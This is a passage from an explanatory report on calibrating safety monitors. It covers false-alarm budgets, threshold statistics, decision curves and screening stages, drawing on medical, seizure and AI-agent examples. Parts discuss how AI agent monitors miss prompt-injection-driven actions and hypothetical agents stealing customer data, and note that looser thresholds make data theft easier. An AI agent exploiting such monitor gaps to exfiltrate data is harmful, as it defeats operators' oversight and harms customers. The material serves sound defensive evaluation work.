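Patients over 69 account for about a quarter of the stays but roughly 60% of the false alerts. The two older groups differ much less in precision than in false-alarm rate, because sepsis is also more common in the oldest patients. An evaluator who compared groups only by precision would miss most of the difference. The model also misses nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest group, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't mean it serves that group well.

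For an AI monitor, the groups could be languages, task types or customers. In the earlier example, authorised security tests make up 1% of clean transcripts and receive all the false flags. The monitor interrupts about 1% of clean transcripts overall but 98.5% of these tests. A security firm would find the service unusable, although the overall rate is only a quarter of the 3.9% expected with independent errors. Raising the threshold for that firm would reduce the interruptions but also make it easier for an agent to steal data during an authorised test. The company can see this trade-off only if it measures both recall and the false-alarm rate for each group.

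### Letting software read the alarms first

Much of the review work seems avoidable if a second model reads the alarms first and passes on only the suspicious ones. Running a model on 402 transcripts a day costs little for a company that already scores 400,000 steps. Suppose the second model passes on 90% of the real incidents and 10% of the false alarms. Reviewers then get 48 alarms instead of 402, find an incident in 19% of them, and spend eight hours instead of 67.

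The saving depends on how the second model performs on the monitor's false alarms. These transcripts are harder to classify than ordinary clean ones because something in them has already triggered the monitor. If the second model reacts to the same dummy passwords and forwards half of the false alarms, reviewers get 205 alarms and need 34 hours. A false-alarm rate measured on random clean transcripts wouldn't show this, so evaluators should test the second model on the monitor's false alarms. In Raghav's experiment with agents that held a secret, requiring a second detector to agree didn't improve on the probe alone.

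The second model also dismisses one real incident a day in this example. To catch such errors, the company could have people check a tenth of the 354 dismissed alarms, which would take another six hours a day. They would find a dismissed incident only about once every ten days.

Wong and colleagues (2026) suggest having a bedside nurse quickly check alerts to separate correct ones from false ones. This spares the doctors but adds to the nurses' work, so the hospital has to count the nurses' time as well.

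With either kind of screening, the monitor and the screening step act as a single monitor, and only the alarms that pass both reach a reviewer. In the more favourable example, this combined monitor has a recall of 90% per incident and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per clean transcript. Customers benefit from the lower false-alarm rate only if the second model gives its verdict before the software blocks the agent. Every flagged action, including the harmless ones, then has to wait for that verdict.

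## Setting the threshold by a false-alarm budget

If the company's reviewers have time for about 100 false alarms a day, the monitor can wrongly flag at most 1% of the 9,990 clean transcripts. This limit is a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept, and it determines the threshold:

maximise recall, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ budget.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall is highest at the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. The company can find that threshold from clean transcripts alone, and needs incidents only to measure how many the monitor catches.

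The transcripts used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to train and test the monitor. Clean transcripts from the training data tend to get unusually low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new traffic. A threshold chosen on the test data makes the test results too optimistic.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this second effect on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts. For attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, they counted how often a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. With thresholds chosen on the test transcripts at a 10% false-alarm budget, the best monitor's first flag fell in this interval in about half of the attacks. Choosing the thresholds on separate transcripts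 instead lowered the share by about 12 percentage points on average for monitors based on the same language model.

After setting the threshold, the company should freeze it. If the test shows too many false alarms and the company adjusts the threshold, it has used the test data for calibration and needs new transcripts for the next test.

### Calibrating on the highest score

A transcript contains a flag exactly when its highest step score reaches the threshold, so the company can keep only the highest score from each clean transcript and use those scores to set the threshold. This controls the false-alarm rate per transcript directly. Unlike the compounding formula, it doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the highest scores already reflect any clustering of false flags within a transcript.

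The method also works with other alarm rules. If an alarm requires two flags in a row, the company can take the lower score from each pair of neighbouring steps and keep the highest of these. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on the highest score of each successful agent run, since its monitor predicts which runs will fail. Gao does the same for whole tasks, some of which include ten attempts.

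Suppose the company takes the highest score from each of 100 clean transcripts and sets the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. The monitor would flag four of the 100 transcripts, but its false-alarm rate on all clean traffic could be well above 4%, because the sample may have contained unusually few suspicious-looking transcripts.

### Why a 5% budget needs 59 clean units

A result about order statistics, which are the values of a sample sorted by size, gives the chance of such an error. Let *m* be the number of independent clean transcripts and α the budget, and set the threshold just above the *r*-th highest score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if fewer than *r* of the *m* transcripts came from the highest-scoring share α of all clean traffic. Each transcript has probability α of coming from that share, so

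P(true rate > α) = P(fewer than *r* successes in *m* trials with success probability α).

This is a binomial probability. Gao chooses the largest *r* for which it is at most 5%, which gives 95% confidence that the threshold's false-alarm rate is within the budget. Tied scores can only lower the actual rate.

The strictest option is *r* = 1, a threshold just above the highest clean score. The chance of exceeding the budget is then (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this chance to at most δ requires

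*m* ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α).

A 5% false-alarm budget at 95% confidence requires at least 59 clean transcripts, because 0.95⁵⁹ (4.8%) is below 5% and 0.95⁵⁸ (5.1%) is not. With fewer, even a threshold above every score in the sample doesn't give the required confidence.

| Budget | Minimum clean units for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An operator with only the minimum number of clean transcripts, 59 for a 5% budget, gets a very strict threshold. The true false-alarm rate would average 1.7%, so most of the budget would go unused and the monitor might miss incidents that a lower threshold would catch. With 372 transcripts and the same budget, the threshold would be just above the 12th-highest score and the average rate would be 3.2%. With one day's 9,990 clean transcripts and a 1% budget, the company could set the threshold just above roughly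 the 84th-highest score, for an average rate of 0.84%.

The transcripts also have to be free of incidents. A random sample of 299 from the company's traffic has a 26% chance of containing at least one. If an incident had the highest score, the threshold would be set just above it, and the monitor would miss similar incidents. Somebody should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts before the company sets the threshold. This takes little time because only scores near the top affect the threshold.

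Whether the transcripts are independent matters as much as how many there are. If one customer runs the same job 59 times, the transcripts provide little more information than one would. The guarantee also applies only to clean traffic as a whole. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor with a 5% budget wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean cases, but all the false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

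An operator who wants a guarantee for each group of users has to calibrate each group separately. For ten groups and a 5% false-alarm budget, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups raises the minimum from 59 to 104 clean units per group.

### Control on average or with high probability

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares two kinds of guarantee. Control in expectation keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. Control with high probability keeps it within the budget for all but a small share of those samples, such as 5%. Gao's rule gives the high-probability guarantee.

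For control in expectation, the paper uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in the sample + 1) ÷ (clean units in the sample + 1) ≤ budget.

To control the false-alarm rate with high probability, it calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the bound within the budget.

The difference is large in small samples. With 100 clean transcripts and a 5% budget, control in expectation allows four false alarms, while Gao's rule allows one. The threshold that allows four has an average false-alarm rate just under 5%, but its actual rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of samples. Control in expectation also needs only 19 clean units, while Gao's rule needs 59. Control in expectation is reasonable if the company recalibrates often and cares about the average over many months, but not if it sets one threshold and has promised customers that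 the rate will stay below 5%.

Huang and colleagues control the false-alarm rate in expectation, with a 10% budget. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, their monitor wrongly flagged between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful test runs, depending on how far ahead it predicted failure. With 718 successful runs for calibration and another 718 for testing, chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the excess over 10% is only weak evidence that the two sets differed.

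*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested both rules on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. Both rules controlled false alarms as promised. As expected, the rule that controls them in expectation caught more of the wrong solutions than the rule that controls them with high probability.

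The paper also tested two versions of *E-valuator*, which estimates how scores are distributed at each step and weighs the evidence as it accumulates. It tended to catch more wrong solutions than the monitors with a single threshold, but much later. Those monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution. One version of *E-valuator* also exceeded false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

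Keeping false alarms within a budget doesn't ensure high recall. The monitors stayed within the budget in both tests, but their recall differed. On FineHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless responses, they used scores from a model trained to detect harm in that collection and caught nearly all the harmful responses. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, they used scores from a general safety classifier, and recall stayed below 80%.

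Scores that take less compute can also lower recall substantially. At a false-alarm budget of about 30% on Mistral's mathematics solutions, monitors using the separate scoring model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions. Recall was around 50% when they instead used the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its own tokens, which take almost no extra compute to obtain.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applied the 95%-confidence rule to four prediction tasks and compared three monitors on each. One was a probe, one used the visible text, and one combined the two. A clean unit in these tests is one in which the predicted event doesn't occur. These are the results for the combined monitor:

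| Predicted event | Clean units for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, recall | 10% budget: false alarms, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message concerns a high-stakes situation | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| A model refuses a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| An agent follows a hidden instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| A browser agent fails its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

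For the project, Gao required a recall of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. An operator might accept less. Adding the probe still helped on the first two tasks, raising recall at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% and from 61% to 72%.

In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data. Leaving these out hardly changed the combined monitor's results. Its recall was 71% at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget.

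The gap between AUROC and recall was widest on AgentDojo. A probe that averages the model's activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, the highest of the monitors there. At the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% budget it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either budget. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC is for single attempts, while the threshold had to allow for the highest score among all the safe attempts in a case.

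The other AgentDojo monitors instead exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget, flagging 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). Gao classes the test as having insufficient data because it included 38 unsafe cases rather than the planned minimum of 40, though two more would hardly have changed the conclusions.

### Why budgeted thresholds fail

Gao attributes the failures to three problems that need different remedies: too few clean units, poor separation among the highest scores, and a shift between the calibration and test data.

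When there are too few clean units for the budget, Gao's procedure sets an infinite threshold. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is zero however good or bad it is. This happened in the browser test, which had 23 independent task templates for calibration, while even a 10% budget requires 29. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same template don't count as independent units.

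A small sample can also reduce recall when a threshold does exist. In the refusal test at the 10% budget, the probe caught 78% of refusals. Without the safety margin for 95% confidence, it would have caught 81%, but its false-alarm rate on the test data would have been 11.4%. With more clean units, the margin could be smaller.

**Poor separation among the highest scores.** More data would have helped much less at the 5% budget, where removing the safety margin would have raised the probe's recall only from 72% to 75%. Too many refusals scored no higher than the highest-scoring clean requests. AUROC hides this problem because it averages recall over all false-alarm rates.

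Gao therefore trained another version of the refusal probe to maximise partial AUROC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected by AUROC would have rejected the probe that did better at that budget. But Gao had already seen the test results, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. A separate attempt aimed at the 5% budget lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

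The guarantee applies only if future clean traffic resembles the calibration sample. On AgentDojo at the 10% budget, the threshold was just above the fifth-highest of 100 clean scores, so the expected number of false alarms in 75 new cases was about four. The probe Gao had chosen in advance as the main one raised 14. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%, so Gao concludes that the distributions differed.

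Dependence between cases could account for some of that excess. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, according to Pramod and colleagues, and Gao divided 583 cases built from them into training, calibration and test sets that shared no tasks. The 100 clean calibration cases must therefore include several versions of some tasks, and probably came from about 20 tasks. With so few tasks, two random halves of the benchmark could differ a lot, so the 0.17% is probably too low. Even if dependence explains some of the excess, the threshold didn't hold for new tasks, and the remedy is to calibrate on more varied tasks.

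The result from any single attempt would have been a poor guide to how the text monitor performs. Gao repeated the analysis for each of the ten attempts, and only four had enough clean cases to set a threshold at the 5% budget. At the 10% budget, the monitor's recall ranged from 5% to 94% across attempts.

A company can watch for shifts after deployment by counting alarms, without labelling its traffic. Because incidents are rare, most alarms at a 1% budget are false, so the total number of alarms is a good guide to the false-alarm rate. If the company expects about 84 false alarms a day and the monitor raises 200 alarms one day, either the traffic has changed or incidents have increased. Reviewers can tell which by reading some of the flagged outputs, and the company can recalibrate if necessary. A stable number of alarms doesn't show that recall has stayed the same.

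### Tied scores

Some monitors can't meet a budget even with unlimited clean data, because too many clean transcripts share the highest score. Suppose a language model rates each transcript from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of the company's clean transcripts a 10. A threshold of 10 produces about 500 false alarms a day, which exceeds the 1% budget, and any higher threshold produces no alarms. In general, a monitor that flags anything has a false-alarm rate at least as high as the share of clean units with the highest score.

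Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that give suspicion scores from 1 to 10, averaged over five samples. For prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack used in AgentDojo, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate was 63% for a monitor that reads the whole conversation and 86% for another, so neither had a usable threshold at the 10% budget. The same two monitors caught about 95% of the attacks in which a user splits up a harmful task.

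The clean transcripts in the injection test also contain the malicious instruction, but the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that judges how harmful the conversation sounds will therefore give many of these transcripts a high score. When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to judge only the agent's actions, it caught 99.7% of the injection attacks within the 10% false-alarm budget.

Huang and colleagues found tied scores with finite-state automata, simple models that place each agent run in one of a small number of states after every step. Each state has one estimated risk of failure, so many runs have the same highest score. They trained 48 automata directly on agent records and set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget. Twenty-five of the automata, including all 12 for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, raised no alert on any test run.

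Another set of automata, built with the help of the paper's main monitor, a neural network, shows how this happens. WebArena provided 136 successful runs for calibration, and the 10% budget allowed alerts on at most 12 of them. But between 15 and 62 successful runs reached the highest-risk state, depending on the automaton, so the threshold had to be set above that state's risk and no run could trigger an alert. These automata still had 90% to 97% of the neural network's AUPRC, because ties among the highest-risk runs barely affect the overall ranking. The network gave almost every run a different maximum score and caught between 51% and 66% of failing runs at the same budget.

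Finer scores can solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues built automata with more states on SkillsBench, another benchmark, the number of silent automata fell from 13 of 24 to one, while AUPRC changed by less than 0.03. Averaging more samples might have a similar effect for a language model that gives scores from 1 to 10, unless the model gives the same clean transcripts a 10 every time.

Operators can also accept a rate slightly above the budget. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested software that detects fraud against AI agents that make payments. Srivastava and Paul allowed the software to block 1% of clean sessions, but in three separately generated datasets it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The only threshold that would have kept strictly within the budget was above every score in the data, so it would have blocked nothing. They accepted the excess and reported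 the actual rates. Had they reported only the budget, readers would have assumed that the rate was at most 1%.

When scores are tied, implementation details can change which runs trigger alerts. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at the next number the computer can represent above the chosen score, to exclude runs tied at that score. Their original software rounded the difference away, so the tied runs still triggered alerts, which inflated the measured recall and false alarms of several automata. An evaluator can catch such errors by comparing the number of calibration units that reach the threshold with the number the rule allows.

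### Recall at different budgets

A recall figure is hard to interpret without its budget. Srivastava and Paul recalibrated the same fraud detectors for four budgets and measured the share of fraudulent sessions that they flagged for review. If the company's monitor had the same recall and used each budget in full, its ten daily incidents and 9,990 clean transcripts would give these results:

| Budget | Recall | Incidents caught per day | False alarms per day |
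|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 2.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 4.4 | 999 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 6.9 | 1,998 |

Raising the false-alarm budget from 1% to 5% adds about 220 false alarms for each extra incident caught. Going from 5% to 10% could double the false alarms without catching anything more, and going from 10% to 20% adds about 400 for each extra incident. Recall figures measured at different false-alarm rates are therefore not directly comparable. In the same study, a language model caught 26% of attacks visible in an agent's reasoning and wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean sessions, while a set of text patterns caught 20% with no false alarms. It isn't clear from these figures which is better at a 5% budget.

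An observed false-alarm rate of zero also needs an upper limit. In a separate check, the text patterns flagged none of 80 legitimate texts. Srivastava and Paul report this as a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8% with 95% confidence. They use the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean units tested when none of them raised a false alarm.

Srivastava and Paul set one budget for the combined score of all their detectors. When they gave each of seven detectors its own 10% budget, the false alarms added up and 47% of sessions went to review. With a single 10% budget, the detectors flagged 6.5% to 7.6% of clean sessions in three datasets.

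The sessions are synthetic, although their prices and failure rates come from real payments at the researchers' company. The overall recall also depends on the mix of fraud in the sessions. At the 10% budget, the detectors caught every session in which an agent used a false identity, but for eight of the 20 kinds of fraud they did no better than chance. Each kind has only about 30 sessions, so the recall for any one kind can be off by 19 percentage points.

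Overcharging is one of the kinds of fraud that the detectors mostly miss. Fraudulent sellers in the benchmark charge 15% to 70% more than the quoted price, but legitimate prices also change, and almost 5% of legitimate purchases cost at least 45% more than the quote. At the 10% false-alarm budget, the detectors don't flag increases of up to 45%, and they catch 3% of overcharging. To catch much more, they would have to flag about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

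## Weighing missed incidents against false alarms

Whether it makes sense to flag a fifth of legitimate purchases to catch more overcharging depends on what a false alarm costs and what a correct one saves. Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains an incident, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *A* the loss that a correct alarm averts, after paying for the review. An alarm is worth raising if its expected gain exceeds its expected cost:

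*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *A*).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the rule this way for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the benefit of a correct alarm to the harm of a false one. If that ratio is nine to one, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose the company's reviewers cost $60 an hour, so a 10-minute review of a false alarm costs $10. In a mild incident, an agent emails a draft to the wrong colleague, and a timely alarm saves $90 of cleanup. In a severe incident, an agent copies customer files to an outside server. This causes $10,000 of damage, half of which a reviewer can prevent. The thresholds are 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%, for the mild incident and 10 ÷ (10 + 5,000), or 0.2%, for the severe one.

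If errors are independent, the monitor raises 402 alarms a day, and 2.5% of them are correct. With ten severe incidents a day, the correct alarms save $50,000 and the false ones cost $3,920. With ten mild incidents, the correct alarms save only $900, so the company would do better to switch the monitor off or make it much stricter. If nine incidents are mild and one is severe, a correct alarm saves $581 on average and the threshold is 1.7%. A monitor that scored mild and severe incidents separately could use a different threshold for each.

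The rule applies to each alarm individually, so an alarm with a probability below the threshold isn't worth reading, even when the average alarm is well worth reading.

It also requires a probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. On a benchmark where half of the transcripts contain an incident, nine in ten transcripts that score 0.9 may be bad. In the company's traffic, where clean transcripts are 999 times as common as bad ones, a transcript with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being bad. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every man's predicted risk of aggressive prostate cancer by ten. The ranking stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and decline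 a biopsy he needed.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the rule into a way of comparing prediction models. Their example was a decision in prostate surgery. As *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains, leaving the seminal vesicles in place risks a recurrence if the cancer has spread to them, while removing them can cause incontinence. With *t* as the probability at which somebody would just choose to act, and *n* as the number of cases,

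net benefit = hits ÷ *n* − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The last factor equals *C* ÷ *A*, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of hits. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases per 100 people with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*, alongside the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none.

The table below gives the net benefit, in incidents per day, of two versions of the company's monitor. The version with independent errors catches ten incidents and raises 392 false alarms. The version with errors in runs of five catches eight incidents and raises 80 false alarms. Reviewing nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

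| *t* | False alarms worth one caught incident | Independent errors | Errors in runs of five | Review every transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 9.2 | 7.8 | −10 |
| 1% | 99 | 6.0 | 7.2 | −91 |
| 5% | 19 | −10.6 | 3.8 | −516 |
| 10% | 9 | −33.6 | −0.9 | −1,100 |

The version with independent errors is better when *t* is below about 0.6%, and the other version is better between there and 9.1%. Above 9.1%, the company should review nothing. In general, a monitor with only a yes-or-no output does more harm than good when *t* exceeds the monitor's precision.

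If a monitor gives probabilities, the evaluator flags every case with a probability of at least *t* and counts again for each *t*, so the flags change along the curve. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, did this for 740 men who had a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. They judged that men would reasonably set their threshold for wanting a biopsy somewhere between a 10% and 40% risk of cancer. A man whose threshold is 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Across that range, their model had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for everyone or for no one, so nobody had to agree on a single threshold.

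### Recall against false alarms per day

Readers can apply their own costs more directly if a paper plots incident recall against false alarms per day. The previous section applied the recall figures from a fraud benchmark to the company's traffic at four false-alarm budgets. Which of those settings is best depends on how many false alarms one caught incident is worth:

| Setting | Incidents caught per day | False alarms per day | Best if one caught incident is worth |
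|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | under 38 false alarms |
| 1% budget | 2.6 | 100 | 38 to 222 |
| 5% budget | 4.4 | 500 | 222 to 599 |
| 10% budget | 4.4 | 999 | never best |
| 20% budget | 6.9 | 1,998 | 599 to 2,578 |
| Review every transcript | 10 | 9,990 | over 2,578 |

Each boundary is the number of extra false alarms divided by the number of extra incidents caught. Catching a severe incident is worth 500 false alarms to the company, so it should choose the 5% budget. Any value from 222 to 599 leads to the same choice, so a rough estimate is enough.

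On an ROC curve, which uses rates instead of daily counts, Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best point is where the slope equals

(1 − *b*) ÷ *b* × *C* ÷ *A*,

with *b* as the base rate. For severe incidents in the running example, that is 999 ÷ 500, or about 2. The company should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least two points of recall.

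### Scores with a built-in price

Competitions need one number to rank their entries, and any such number sets an exchange rate between the two errors. Al-Hussaini and Mitchell (2023), in *SeizFt*, describe a seizure detection challenge, which they won, with this score for each task:

score = sensitivity in percent − 0.4 × false alarms per hour.

One percentage point of sensitivity therefore counted as much as 2.5 false alarms an hour, or 60 a day. They report both sensitivity and false alarm rate for four detectors on recordings from two patients, so readers can recalculate the scores with other weights.

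| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizFt | 62.9% | 14.9 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 33.0 |
| AttentionNet | 53.6% | 30.9 | 44.3 | 41.2 | −8.1 |
| ChronoNet | 58.2% | 117.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 | −176.0 |
| ChronoNet, improved training data | 22.2% | 9.8 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 2.6 |

SeizFt scores best at all three false-alarm weights, but the ranking of the other detectors changes with the weight. The original ChronoNet scores higher than the improved version at a weight of 0.3 and lower at 0.4. At any weight above 4.2, a detector that never raises an alarm would score higher than all four.

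The official results, on 31 other patients, include only the combined scores. SeizFt's 47.57 on the first task could mean a sensitivity of 47.57% with no false alarms or 87.57% with 100 false alarms an hour. A clinic that would give false alarms a different weight therefore can't recalculate the ranking.

The challenge also measured sensitivity per seizure but counted false alarms per epoch, a short fixed stretch of recording. Shah points out in *Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics for Automatic Seizure Detection* that one event can produce several false alarms this way. With one-second epochs, a single false detection lasting 30 seconds would count as 30 false alarms, so the 0.4 isn't the penalty for one interruption.

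Familiar research metrics also imply how many false alarms a caught incident is worth. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy is at the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. This threshold is the right choice only if *t* equals the base rate, which in the running example means that one caught incident is worth 999 false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn applied the same criterion to a model that predicts death from heart disease and got a cutoff of 0.306. For anyone whose *t* was much higher or lower, the yes-or-no test based on this cutoff was worse than treating everyone or no one.

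The number of false alarms that one caught incident is worth under F1 depends on how good the detector is. If each incident has at most one alarm, F1 equals twice the hits divided by the sum of incidents and alarms. An extra alarm with probability *p* of catching an incident adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* reports a competition in which the best F1 was 32%. At that level, an extra alarm helps if it has more than a 16% chance of catching a seizure, which makes a caught seizure worth about five false alarms. For a detector with an F1 of 80%, a caught seizure would be worth only 1.5 false alarms, although missing one is just as bad for the patient.

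### Which error to fix

Operators who set a false-alarm budget argue that they know how many alarms their reviewers can read but not how much harm an incident does. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, supports the point about harm, describing the profit and loss as impossible to measure in most applications. Calibrating to a budget also requires only clean transcripts.

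But a budget implies how many false alarms a caught incident is worth, even if nobody states the number. In the fraud example, a 1% budget is the best choice only if a caught incident is worth 38 to 222 false alarms. If it is worth 500, moving to a 5% budget would gain the company another $5,000 a day after paying for the extra reviews. Defenders of budgets can reply that reviewers take months to hire and that unread alarms prevent nothing. That justifies setting this month's threshold to fit the current team, but it doesn't justify keeping the team that size for another year.

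Others would set a limit on the miss rate, because one severe incident can outweigh the work of hundreds of reviews. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a method that can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, and recommends its high-probability version when a single violation would do serious harm and there is enough calibration data. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent incidents, by the same arithmetic that requires 59 clean units for a 5% false-alarm limit. A company with one severe incident a year won't have that many. A limit on misses also doesn't restrict the number of alarms. The fraud detectors reached only 69% recall even with almost 2,000 false alarms a day.

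Simulated incidents can supply the numbers, but the guarantee covers only real incidents that resemble them. The company can do without a monitor for some dangerous actions. If agents ask to delete a production database 20 times a day, a person can approve or reject each request, and the alarm burden is 20 reviews a day.

Weighting both errors avoids an arbitrary limit on either, but someone has to estimate the harm of a data leak that hasn't happened. Vickers and colleagues answer this objection in their guide by arguing that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model can't guide a decision anyway. A range of weights is often enough, as in the biopsy study, but not always. If the company can say only that a caught incident is worth between 100 and 10,000 false alarms, four of the six settings in the fraud example remain possible, and the company will probably choose between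 them based on its review capacity.

### Review, block or stop

Both *C* and *A* depend on what happens after an alarm. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example in which a drug has a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking when a patient's heart attack risk is above 10% if it prevents a tenth of heart attacks, or above 5% if it prevents a fifth. A more effective response to an alarm lowers the threshold in the same way, unless it also makes each false alarm worse.

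Suppose the company has three possible responses when an agent seems to be copying customer files:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Loss averted in a real theft | Best above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review while the agent continues | $10 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Block the command until a reviewer clears it | $100 | $8,000 | 2.9% |
| Stop the run and discard its work | $500 | $9,500 | 21% |

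The second and third thresholds come from comparing each response with the milder one above it. Blocking costs $90 more than reviewing and averts $3,000 more, so it is better above 90 ÷ 3,090, or 2.9%. Between 1.2% and 2.9%, blocking is better than doing nothing, but reviewing is better still. The company's average alarm, at 2.5%, falls within this range, so it justifies a review rather than a block.

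Stopping a chatbot partway through harmful instructions prevents only the harm from text the user hasn't yet seen. If most of the procedure is already on the screen, *A* is small and the threshold should be high. A faster monitor prevents more harm and can use a lower threshold. Wrongly stopping an answer may also do little harm if the user can ask again, and stopping early saves the computation needed for the remaining text.

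### Effects on the whole system

Tests on labelled outputs don't include what happens after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do, for machines such as cars and drones:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor

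availability cost = work done without the monitor − work done with it

Each measure is an average over test situations. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If every missed error does one unit of harm and every false alarm loses one unit of work, the measures reduce to recall and miss rate, each multiplied by the share of wrong outputs, and false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of right outputs.

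Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car that braked for pedestrians, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. A monitor stopped the car when the camera image or the detections looked faulty. Measured by detection errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, which corresponds to 76% recall and a 9% false-alarm rate. When measured by what happened to the car, it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of the simulations, and reduced availability by 80%. Any emergency stop ended the drive, so one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time. The estimate of one half is rough because there were only about eight accidents.

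A false alarm can also be dangerous in itself. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejected emergency landing places for a drone if they seemed unsafe. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate place, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land. Rejecting a safe place sometimes left no other safe option. Blocking an AI agent halfway through moving a database could do similar damage, which *C* should include.

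*C* can be large even if false alarms are harmless. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the three measures to software that locates runways in camera images and errs on about 20% of the images. Three monitors together rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes evaluations that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. The company could do this with agents in a test environment. If all ten daily incidents are thefts and the software blocks them as in the table above, thefts would cost $100,000 a day without the software (the unmonitored hazard). The software would prevent $80,000 of that (the safety gain) and leave $20,000 (the residual hazard), even though incident recall is practically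 100%. If customers wait two hours for each review, the availability cost is 784 customer hours a day.

### A cheap stage before a strong one

In the earlier example of a second model that screens alarms, the monitor's threshold stayed the same. Screening also lets the company lower that threshold, because the second model removes many of the extra false alarms.

Suppose the first stage performs like the fraud detectors, and a stronger and more expensive model catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts. If the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates:

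| Arrangement | Incidents reaching reviewers | False alarms | Transcripts the strong model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, 1% budget | 2.6 | 100 | 0 |
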